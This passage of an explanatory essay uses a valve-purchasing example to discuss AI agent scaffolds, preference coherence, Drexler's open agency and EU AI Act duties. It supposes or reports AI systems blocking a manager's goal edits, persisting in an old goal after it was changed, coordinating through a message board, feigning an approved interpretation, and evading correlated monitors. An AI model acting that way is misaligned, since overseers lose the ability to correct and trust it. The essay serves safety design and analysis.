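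Suppose the valve company has such a gap between supplier A, which is cheap, and supplier D, which has low emissions. A broker offers D in exchange for A, then offers A back for a fee of 10. The system has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up with its old contract and 10 less. Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The system gave up A in the first swap, and having A and paying 10 is worse than having A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps D. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences.

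The rule requires a memory of rejected options. A model has no such memory between calls, but a scaffold can supply it by keeping a ledger. The scaffold can therefore protect the system from this kind of money pump, even though neither the system nor its model maximizes any utility function.

The same rule works less well on the cycle among A, B and C. After swapping A for C, the system would refuse B because it ranks B below A. It would stop with C and a loss of 10, instead of the 20 it loses with the simpler ledger, but it has to act against its preference for B over C. When the agent's preferences have a gap, the rule only settles choices they leave open, but when they form a cycle, every rule must override one of them.

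Critics reply that an agent following Thornley's rule will eventually look as if it has complete preferences, because its past choices determine more and more of its later ones. That may be true, but which preferences it appears to have will depend on the order in which it received the offers. Others object that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Even on a broader definition, getting from avoiding losses to maximizing utility still requires assuming completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

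### Committees with vetoes

Incomplete preferences arise naturally when several parties must agree. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a two-member committee that chooses pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve any change. The committee refuses to swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse, but accepts a pizza with both. No series of trades can return it to its original pizza at a loss, because each member vetoes any trade that leaves him worse off. Wentworth shows that for a finite set of options, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee in which every member has a veto.

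Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders agree only to exchanges that suit them, so the market as a whole is hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes it. The trades the market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on their earlier trades. A market can thus be coherent, in the sense of avoiding sure losses, without having one set of goals.

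The three samples whose majority votes formed a Condorcet cycle can be protected in the same way. If every swap needs unanimous approval, one sample always votes against it, so the system keeps its contract with A and nobody has to decide which preference to discard. But this rule can also leave a system stuck with an option that every sample ranks below some alternative, if they don't all prefer the same one.

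Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that this is a serious weakness. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), the two authors share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it. Either can veto an exchange.

| Topping | Value to Wentworth | Value to Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
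| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes. Suppose that over 100 pizzas, Wentworth's concession would turn 12 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and Lorell's would turn 24 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. Wentworth would gain 36 points in total and Lorell nothing, so Lorell has no reason to agree. If a coin toss decides whether Lorell's concession applies, it changes only 12 pizzas on average. The average number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 12 mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, and each man gains 12 points on average.

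Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees will keep making such deals until their joint preferences are complete and match a single utility function. They present this as a sketch and list several open problems. For instance, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they may disagree about which offers will come. The argument also treats gaps in preferences as disagreements between members, but a single agent that cannot compare two options may have no members who would gain from a contract.

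A team of AI agents does have separate members, but someone has to arrange the deal between them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or the training process could do this, and Grace also describes a route to coherence through a system's makers. If the price agent and the delivery agent keep blocking each other, the developer can tell both to count each day of delay as a cost of 50. The team can then rank any two offers that differ only in price and date.

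The company may also want to keep some vetoes, because if it set an exchange rate between price and safety instead, a large enough discount would outweigh a failed audit. Thornley similarly hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. Wentworth and Lorell consider their argument bad news for that plan, because such an agent would have an incentive to complete its preferences. A scaffolded team can complete its preferences only if it has the means to change the rules that create the veto.

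### Whether the system wants the valves

Soares argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are nearly the same. By wanting, he means behaviour that keeps steering toward an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people would reasonably describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Real-world events constantly disrupt plans, so anything that completes a long task must be able to correct course toward its target. Soares adds that this target may differ from the one its developers trained it for.

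Critics answer that a person can complete a long task by asking a model at each step which action would best achieve X, without the model wanting X. If the person asks about Y instead, the model suggests actions that achieve Y. Similarly, a chess program overcomes every defence on the board but does nothing to stop a person from tipping the board over.

Much of this disagreement comes from where people draw the boundary. The model in the valve buyer turns one text into another and then stops. The whole system, however, meets much of Soares's description:

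| Obstacle | What the system does | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier cancels | Finds another supplier | The model's planning and the critics' checks |
| The server loses power | Resumes the unfinished order | The task state |
| The history grows too long | Keeps pursuing the same goal | The scaffold puts the goal back into each prompt |
| The manager changes the goal | Pursues the new goal | The file and the permission to edit it |

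The system wants the valves in the behavioural sense, since it works around the first three obstacles. Unlike the agent Soares fears, it is built to accept the manager's change. He expects a sufficiently capable agent to treat people who try to stop it as one more obstacle.

Whether it does so is an empirical question. A tester can edit the goal halfway through a task and compare the system's actions with those of a system that had the new goal from the start. If the old goal persists, something besides the file was also steering the system. In the investment-fund tests, some agents kept pursuing profit after the researchers had changed the goal in their instructions.

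This separates the two halves of Soares's argument. Long tasks require something that keeps returning to the target, but that could be in the weights or the scaffold. The worry about unintended targets applies to both, because a model can pick up a goal in training that nobody wrote down, and a manager can write the wrong goal in the file, although people can at least read it there.

### Whether the system would seek resources

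Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. AI risk researchers call them instrumental goals, and fear that a capable agent would pursue them whatever its final goal was. Keeping the final goal in a file does not prevent this. If the scaffold prompts a planner at every step for the best way to get the valves, the planner may return a plan that starts with getting a bigger budget.

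Whether such steps follow depends on the content of the goal, starting with whether more resources would improve the result. An instruction to maximize profit gives the planner a reason to acquire money without limit. An order for 500 valves looks safer because it has an end point. But delivery is never certain, and if each supplier independently delivers on time with probability 0.9, duplicate orders raise the chance of success:

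| Suppliers with a full order | Chance that 500 valves arrive on time (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 99.99 |

A planner told only to make delivery as likely as possible would keep ordering, but the original budget of 40,000 prevents that. It would also stop at two suppliers if the target in the file were a 95% chance of success, which is satisficing in Simon's sense. A goal with no end point, such as keeping the factory supplied, gives the planner a lasting reason to build up stock and secure exclusive contracts.

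Resources also have to be available to the system. The planner may propose a larger budget, but the ordering interface can still reject any order above the limit, provided the system can't edit that limit. The system could then send a person a request to raise it, which is harmless if the person understands the reason for the request.

Self-protection works the same way. The text file that holds the goal does nothing to prevent edits, but if the planner predicts that the manager may cancel the order, removing his access to the file could be an effective way to get the valves. The scaffold sends the current goal with every call, so at each step the planner has a reason to protect that goal from the next edit. The system will not do this if it cannot change the manager's permissions, or if its instructions rank his edits above the delivery.

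All these limits are easier to set when the planner pursues only the goal in the file. If the model has a goal of its own, it could seek resources for it through purchases that also fit the manager's instructions, and nothing in the goal file would reveal this.

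## Deciding where to aim alignment effort

Alignment work tries to make AI systems do what people intend. When a purchasing system does something else, the company can look for a better model, rewrite the scaffold or change how people review orders. It seldom has the money for all three, and diagnosing the failure helps it choose among them.

| Failure | How it shows | Part to repair | Test of the repair |
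|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeated runs of one task disagree | Checks, retries or voting in the scaffold | Rerun the tasks and confirm that total error fell, because runs can also agree on a wrong answer |
| Repeated model error | Nearly every run makes the same mistake | The model, or a check that does not depend on it | Try new cases of the same kind in new wording |
| Wrong stored goal | The work passes every check, but the factory rejects it | The goal file and the way people approve it | Plant a wrong quantity and see whether anyone catches it before work starts |
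| Constraint lost at handover | A rule in the request is missing from a later prompt | The messages between agents | Search the new prompts for the rule and count violations in the drafts |
| Exploited evaluator | Options with high scores turn out badly | The evaluator, or a different check on the winning option | Let a new attacker search the repaired system for weaknesses |
| Inattentive reviewer | The reviewer approves nearly everything | The reviewer's workload and information | Mix known bad cases into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches |

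When one part of a system makes a mistake, it is sometimes better to repair a different part. KataGo passed too early in some games, and a rule in ordinary code fixed that without retraining.

### Tracing one failure

Suppose the valve-buying team orders from a supplier that has not passed the safety audit. A human buyer, who now approves every order, let it through. The developer has the saved inputs and works through the possible causes:

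1. She reruns the order 30 times, and it goes to the unaudited supplier 27 times. Random error would not produce such a regular result.
2. She gives the model the whole request and all the quotes in one prompt. It picks an audited supplier in 29 of 30 runs, so it can apply the rule when it has it.
3. She compares the goal file with the factory's request. Both contain the audit rule.
4. She replaces the supplier's sales text with a plain list of price, quantity and date. The result stays the same, so the supplier's wording did not trick the system.
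5. She searches the saved prompts. The planner received the audit rule, but the order writer's instructions mention only price, quantity and date. The rule disappeared at the handover.
6. She looks at the human buyer's screen. It shows the price and the delivery date, and nothing about audits.

She makes the scaffold copy the rule into every prompt, and has the ordering software reject any order without a valid audit certificate. She then runs 300 test orders in which an unaudited supplier is the cheapest. If none goes through, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. She also has to count violations in the draft orders, because the certificate check would stop bad orders even if the new prompts had no effect.

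To test the review, she mixes 20 orders from unaudited suppliers into the buyer's normal queue and sets the software to hold them whatever the buyer decides. The buyer catches 9. After she adds the certificate to the screen, the buyer catches 19 of another 20. That is a clear improvement, although the 95% interval for the new catch rate extends down to 75%.

### Accidents without a broken part

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues against blaming a failure on one person's carelessness alone, as the manager might have done with the buyer. She treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, because parts that each work as specified can cause an accident together.

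The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. The most likely cause was a brief false signal from the leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that such signals could occur, but the software's requirements did not include them.

According to Leveson, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the process and feedback about its current state. The human buyer had the goal and the authority to reject the order but no feedback about the audit, so a more careful person looking at the same screen could have approved the same order. Engineers using Leveson's method also ask what happens if a control action is missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. Asking this would show the valve team that a critic's veto is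 useless if it arrives after the order has gone out.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" safety to mean assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns a model across all its uses, such as whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make bombs. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* takes the stricter view that checking a model's safety is meaningless without requirements to check it against, just as engineers test a bar against the requirements of the larger system it will go into. That goes too far for requirements that almost every use shares, such as that a model not hide its errors from the people checking it.

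### Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a harmful web page. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. A model that writes it has no access to the page, so it can't distinguish the request from ordinary office work. It could avoid helping the criminal only by refusing to write such emails for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links. Companies that host models can also review an account's hundreds of requests, which reveal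 more about the account's purpose than any single request.

The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, but they don't develop that case. They also name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model alignment useless, the disagreement is mainly about how much safety work belongs in the model and how much belongs elsewhere.

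Most published safety research concerns training. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports an audit of all 28,560 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025, which found 8 to 12 times as much work on safety measures during training as on measures during use. The paper argues for judging an agent's whole course of action, together with evidence that others can check. The imbalance is a reason to look for neglected problems in deployed systems, but it doesn't show that the next project there would be worth more than another on training. Machine-learning conferences attract papers on training, and companies may leave much of their deployment work unpublished.

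### Drexler's services and agencies

Narayanan and Kapoor want safeguards around whatever model people use, while Eric Drexler wants developers to organize the AI itself so that no part has to be a powerful agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that people could get the benefits of highly capable AI from many services with limited tasks. One service might translate, another design engines, and a third criticize the designs.

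Drexler objected to treating a collection of services as one agent that maximizes a utility function. A program that acts only once can't show inconsistent preferences, so it trivially satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, however capable it is. Services can also have opposing aims, and a client can consult one service or its competitor. But he conceded that people could build a dangerous agent out of services, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it.

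Part of Drexler's 2019 argument now looks wrong. He expected developers to save money by leaving out abilities that a service didn't need, and wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers now use the same general model for translation, planning and programming, presumably because reusing it costs less than building separate models. A planner built on such a model has many abilities that its role doesn't require.

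Drexler's later proposal, the open agency, does not depend on narrow models. It separates the roles, but one large model could in principle fill all of them. He contrasts it with a single agent that plans and acts for itself:

| | Single agent | Open agency | In the valve-buying system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent | People give them to several planners as prompts | Three planners receive the factory's order |
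| Plans | Inside the agent and perhaps unreadable | Written proposals, which critics compare | The planners write three plans, and the company discards two |
| Actions | Whatever serves the agent's goal | Small steps by agents with limited tasks | One agent can place one order |
| Control | People face a powerful and perhaps deceptive agent | Separate monitors help people revise the plan | Another program tracks deliveries |

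Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for fast, narrow tasks such as driving. His design is for work like building a factory, which takes many skills over a long time and already involves separate planners, managers and auditors.

Drexler calls the pattern a Structured Agency Architecture in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he renamed and substantially revised in January 2026. The architecture separates planning, choice, implementation and feedback, and people make the choices with advice from AI. The systems that act have limited authority and resources, but he places no limit on their capability. He says the architecture addresses some failures, mitigates others and leaves some unaddressed.

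The revised essay also changes its view of what people should fear most. Drexler expects developers to select AI systems for pleasing people, much as breeders selected domestic animals, and he worries that the result could damage human judgment and values. He compares this to social media that became addictive because its designers optimized it for engagement. This is awkward for his architecture, which relies on people to choose between plans. If planners learn which plans a manager tends to approve, his approval becomes another score they can exploit. The company should therefore judge plans by later results as well as by how often he accepts them.

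### Goals and plans that people can read and change

The strongest practical reason to work on the scaffold is that people can inspect and edit it. A manager who wants fewer valves can change a number in a file, but nobody knows how to find and edit an equivalent number in a model's weights. In an open agency, planners receive goals as prompts, so Drexler sees no built-in reason for them to resist a change to those goals. The plans must also be clear enough for other components to carry out, and critics can reject any that are poorly explained.

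Written goals can also capture intentions that are hard to put into a formula. *Scaffolded LLMs* summarizes an argument by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein about an experiment with a boat-racing game. Researchers rewarded a program for passing markers along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same markers repeatedly. A developer could instead tell a language agent to win the race and rely on the agent's ordinary understanding of those words.

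People can learn something even about components they can't read. In his 2019 report, Drexler pointed out that a component can't pass on information it never received. He also suggested watching which services a system uses. A system that organizes food production would normally consult services on cooking and delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm. Likewise, a quote agent in the valve team has no reason to open payroll records.

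*Scaffolded LLMs* concludes that a model may attach a meaning to readable text that a human reader would miss, even if nothing is trying to hide it. It cites "glitch tokens", strings of text that made some older GPT-3 models respond strangely, and training data poisoned so that certain contexts would trigger harmful output. The essay says it is unclear how serious this problem is in models with later training.

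A developer can test for it by having a different model paraphrase each plan before the executing agents receive it. If the results change much, either the paraphrase lost a detail or the original wording had an effect that readers could not see. Comparing the two texts closely should usually show which. The test won't reveal a reason the planner left out of the plan altogether.

### The case for working on the model

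A safeguard in the scaffold protects only the people who use that scaffold. Anyone with access to the model can write a different loop without the goal file, the critics or the spending limit. *Scaffolded LLMs* points out that this takes far less skill than improving a model. It also warns that open-source developers could copy whichever agents are best at carrying out instructions such as "make as much money as possible", and so select dangerous ones. Safety training stays with the model in any scaffold, although people who can download the weights may be able to remove it.

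Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the model still can't tell a marketing email from a phishing email, so society needs defences where the outputs arrive. That is a good reply for requests that look innocent, but it does little about a model that will pursue an openly harmful goal for anyone who asks. A company worried about accidents in its own purchasing has less reason to care about someone replacing the scaffold, since it controls the one it uses, but the model's maker has to consider every scaffold that others might use.

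#### Rewriting and reinterpreting the goal

If a goal is kept in a file so that the manager can edit it easily, the system may be able to edit it easily too. *Scaffolded LLMs* calls a separate goal module a double-edged sword for this reason. An agent that wanted to change itself would have trouble working out which weights to alter, but it could rewrite a prompt in one step. A defender of scaffolds can reply that ordinary permissions solve much of this problem, as long as the agent can't change them.

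Permissions don't prevent reinterpretation, because it leaves the text unchanged. *Scaffolded LLMs* repeats Dan Neidle's claim that when he asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, it also tried to report them to the British tax authority. Someone else making the same request might have wanted that extra step. In the valve-buying system, "by 1 November" could mean that the supplier ships the valves by then or that the factory has them by then. A planner could state its interpretation before work starts, and a person could correct it. This catches honest misunderstandings, but a capable model that preferred another reading could state the expected one and then act on the one it preferred. Only its actions would reveal the difference, so the company would have to compare them with the approved interpretation.

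#### Whether planning brings motives

Drexler's proposals need planners without long-term aims of their own. In his 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the writer Scott Alexander was unsure that developers could separate good thinking from agency. Like Gwern, he thought that an AI that directs its own thinking might outperform one that doesn't. He also wondered whether training in simulated worlds, which resembles evolution, would produce agents more easily than services.

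*The Resource Frame* answers that evolution and training select for different things. An animal that failed to preserve itself left no descendants, whereas developers adjust a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler grants that models can learn goal-directed habits from human writing, and that some kinds of training or design can produce agents. He attributes these results to particular choices, which developers can address, rather than to intelligence itself.

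He also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. Someone who claims that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent must rule out all alternatives, while he only needs one design that stays under control. This is logically fair, but a company has to trust the particular model it bought, which may have learned to behave differently from the safe design. Competition may also favour the less safe design. Alexander thought there would eventually be pressure to build agents because services are less effective. Drexler answers that people divide large projects into separate roles because this makes the work better and easier to account for, so the safer design should often be the more useful one. That is plausible for building a factory, but less so for trading or hacking, where waiting for approval can mean losing.

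#### Checks that fail together

If the planner, the critics and the monitors all run on the same model, whatever misleads the planner may also mislead the critics and monitors meant to catch its mistakes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler replies that a system's structure can make it trustworthy even when no single component is reliable. He would give the components opposing roles, vary their training and restrict how they communicate, so that a proposer and its critic would have no shared goal to collude on.

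Different roles don't remove shared blind spots, though. Suppose three critics each miss 10% of bad orders. If their errors are independent, all three will miss one bad order in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average Li and Hai found between open models from different families, all three will miss about 22 in 1,000. Ordinary code that independently catches nine out of ten of those would cut that to about two.

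Restrictions on communication also have to hold in practice. The agents that METR investigated were not supposed to coordinate, but they found a message board. Drexler's reply therefore works best when at least some checks don't depend on a model. But for judgments that code can't make, such as whether a supplier's explanation is honest, it is hard to find a substitute for better models.

#### Who can repair what

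Much of this dispute depends on who can change which part. The valve company can rewrite its prompts, permissions and review screens within a week but probably can't retrain the model. The model's maker can correct a repeated error once for all its customers, but it doesn't know about the company's audit rule or what its buyer sees. Neither can rely on the other to have tested the combination. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents running on the same model, which tests of the model alone would have missed. But if the model had a hidden goal, the valve company's tests might never reveal it.

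### When coherence removes a limit on harm

Inconsistency can protect people from a system with a bad aim, because the system keeps making mistakes as it pursues that aim. A scaffold that corrects those mistakes removes the protection, so greater consistency, which has so far counted as an improvement, can make such a system more dangerous.

Suppose a harmful scheme requires a series of steps that must all succeed, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. A scaffold then adds a checker that catches and corrects 90% of the errors.

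| Steps in the scheme | Chance of success without the checker (%) | Chance of success with the checker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 98 |
| 20 | 36 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 61 |

The checker barely changes the shortest scheme's chance of success, but it makes the longest one about 100 times as likely to succeed. The argument therefore holds for long schemes whose steps the scaffold will check and correct, but not for harm that takes a single step, such as deleting a database, because inconsistency offers little protection there.

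Even for long schemes, the protection is weaker than it looks. A system that can make 1,000 independent attempts at the 100-step scheme without the checker has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit holds only if failed attempts set the system back or alert somebody. Random mistakes also cause harm themselves and disrupt useful work as much as harmful schemes, so few companies would keep a purchasing system unreliable as a safeguard.

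Where alignment effort should go depends a lot on where the bad goal is. If someone wrote it into the goal file, the whole scaffold serves it, including the task state, the retries and the completion test. If training left it in the weights, it is present at every call without help from the scaffold. However, the model would still need a record of its scheme's progress, which an agent that writes its own notes could keep in the task state. A checker that only confirms that each command ran would help such a scheme, but one that also checks how each step serves the written goal might hinder it.

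Developers can measure this effect before release. In a closed test environment, they can give the system a harmful goal and record how far it gets, then repeat the test without the task state, without retries and without voting. If the system gets twice as far with the task state, a version that keeps it needs tighter permissions or closer monitoring. The test measures how well the system pursues a harmful goal it has been given, not how likely it is to acquire one. If the model refuses the goal, testers learn about its refusals but little about the scaffold.

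Hägele and colleagues expect inconsistent models to fail more like industrial accidents, and would give more priority to preventing developers from specifying goals badly in training. A scaffold that removes the inconsistency makes mistakes in training goals more dangerous, as well as mistakes in the goal file. The valve company should therefore confirm the goal before adding anything that makes the system more persistent.

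### How EU law divides the duties

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead gives separate duties to those who make general-purpose models and those who make or use AI systems. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

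The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| | General-purpose models | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The provider of the model | The provider of the system, and the organization that uses it |
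| Main duties | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarize the training data | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust |
| Further duties | For models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack | For the organization using the system: follow the instructions, monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it |
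| Dates | In force since 2 August 2025 for new models. Older models have until 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize thresholds of this kind because the amount of computing is a poor predictor of how people will use a model.

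The Act's duties for high-risk systems cover several of the failures in the diagnostic table. Logs help a developer find a lost constraint, and the overseer must understand the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. But as of October 2026 these duties are not in force, although those on models are. An ordinary valve-buying system would probably never count as high-risk, but the same system would if the company adapted it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Changing the purpose this way could also make the company responsible for the provider's duties, even if it had bought the system from somebody else.

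The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. It doesn't require providers to publish how often repeated runs disagree or whether a model's preferences form cycles, so a company that wants those figures has to ask for them in its contract or measure them itself.
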